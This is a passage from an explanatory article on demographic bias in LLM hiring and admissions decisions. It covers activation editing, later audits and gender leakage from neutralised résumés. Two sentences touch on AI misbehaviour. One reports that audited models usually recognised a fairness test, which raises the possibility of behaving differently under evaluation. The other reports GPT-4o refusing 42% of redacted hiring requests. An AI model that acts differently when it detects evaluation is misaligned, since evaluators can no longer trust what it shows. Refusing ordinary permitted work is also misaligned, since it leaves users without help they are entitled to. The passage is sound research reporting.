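Unlike LEACE, this version of the edit does not guarantee that the groups end up with the same average. Suppose their averages differ by (6, 3) and the standard deviations are 1 and 3. Scaling turns the difference into (6, 1), and the edit removes only the part of the original difference along that direction. This leaves a difference of about (−0.3, 1.9), which a linear classifier could still detect. Testing is therefore needed to show whether the edit removes enough to change decisions.

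### Smaller gaps, but different decisions

The table shows the gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, before and after the edit, with Meta's details in the prompt. Each figure is an average over the four instructions. A positive gap means that Black candidates or women had the higher interview rate. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

| Model | Race, from names | Gender, from names and pronouns | Race, from colleges | Change in MMLU score |
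|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 7.6 → −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 2.6 → 1.0 | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 7.6 → −2.1 | −3.71 |

The edit reduced the racial gap in every model, even when the only cue was a college. The directions came from a separate set of scenarios that signalled race more directly, for instance through names. This transfer is the best evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges, which also differ in prestige and other ways. (Morehouse is a men's college, so its name is a clue to gender too.)

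Karvonen and Marks report that the edit usually brought bias below 1% and always below 2.5%, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. For Gemma 3 12B, the edit left a gap of 5.4 points in favour of women under one instruction and 3.2 points in favour of men under another. If direction is ignored, the average gender gap fell only slightly, from 2.6 points before the edit to 2.3 after it.

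An edit that equalizes treatment can also change the model's standards. With Mistral, the interview rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%. With Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from 59% to 67% for Black candidates and from 48% to 67% for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap does not explain why both of Gemma's rates rose above 59%, so the edit also made the model more lenient. In prompts without the company details, overall rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

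The study is also limited because it treats race as Black or White and gender as male or female, and because its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related edit on generated recommendations. When the prompt contained cues to both race and gender, removing a gender direction from Mistral's activations lowered the paper's measure of gender-related recommendations by 0.169 and changed its measure for race by only 0.004. This suggests that an edit can target gender in generated text too, though a model has much more freedom when making a recommendation than when rewriting a particular sentence.

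### Do newer models show the same bias?

Several later studies found bias in the same direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on hiring and two other tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured the minority group. This may be because safety training overcorrects for older biases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen models by release date and found that those released from July 2024 onwards showed either no racial gap or one that favoured Black candidates.

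An edit that raised women's scores to offset an assumed bias against them would have widened these gaps. Affine concept editing moves both groups to the same point, so it doesn't require an assumption about the direction of the bias.

The bias does not always run in the same direction, however. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore, with added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. The models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

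In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the most recent of these audits, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They found no significant demographic gaps after correcting for the number of comparisons. But their prompts were short and used only names as cues, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias with similar prompts. When the models had to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, they always declared a tie. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually recognised it as a fairness test.

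A model can also make even-handed decisions while its activations still differ between groups. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave three smaller models a modified version of the résumé task. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but activations along a direction that represented expertise still differed. That direction could affect decisions. Steering Gemma 2 2B along it raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 25%.

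None of these audits tested affine concept editing, so they neither confirm nor contradict its results.

### Gender in text that has been neutralised

Removing names can work when names are the only cue to gender. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models Japanese résumés under men's and women's names. Those with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore gender made little difference. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost the whole gap. The design nearly guaranteed this, because the name was the only difference between the résumés. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the redacted requests.

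Real résumés contain more clues to gender. In the Singapore study, models inferred gender from details like "building custom PCs" and "baking pastries", with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980 out of 1. Tan and colleagues chose these details as stereotypes, which partly explains the high scores.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tests this more realistically on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. A language model neutralised each applicant's name, pronouns, titles, family roles and gendered organisations, choosing wording to fit the context. It left other people's gender unchanged, and a second model checked for anything the first had missed. Although this is much more careful than using a substitution table, a classifier could still predict gender from vectors of the neutralised text, with an AUC of 0.813, compared with 0.996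 for the originals.

Removing all information about gender from the vectors can also remove information about qualifications. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for 40 places, and the 40 best applicants are 25 women and 15 men. If the vectors contain no information about gender, any selection based on them will admit 20 women and 20 men on average, so it cannot reliably choose the 40 best. Karvonen and Marks could not have detected this loss, because the candidates they compared had identical qualifications.

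Isley and colleagues instead had a language model score each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses. A classifier could predict gender from these scores with an AUC of only 0.617, and a person can check what each score measures. The method suits decisions about applicants, but it doesn't produce a neutral version of the text.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each paired with 40 names. The researchers then removed the names and used fixed rules to neutralise gendered job titles. A classifier could still predict whether the model had been given a man's or a woman's name, with an AUC of 0.900 for GPT-4o mini and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

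One of the strongest clues to gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist. GPT-4o mini used it more for women, and used the gendered words "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" more for men. The rules changed both gendered words to "Fach-mann/-frau" but left "Fachkraft" unchanged. Each term could then refer to anyone, but the choice between them still revealed gender.

A substitution table could remove this clue by changing all three words to "Fachkraft". It would need another entry for "Profi" ("professional"), which Gemini used more for men, and someone would first have to discover each such word. Leininger and colleagues point out that leakage alone does not prove an employer's system would discriminate. As a simpler precaution, they suggest that applicants who use a language model to write a résumé leave their name out of the prompt.
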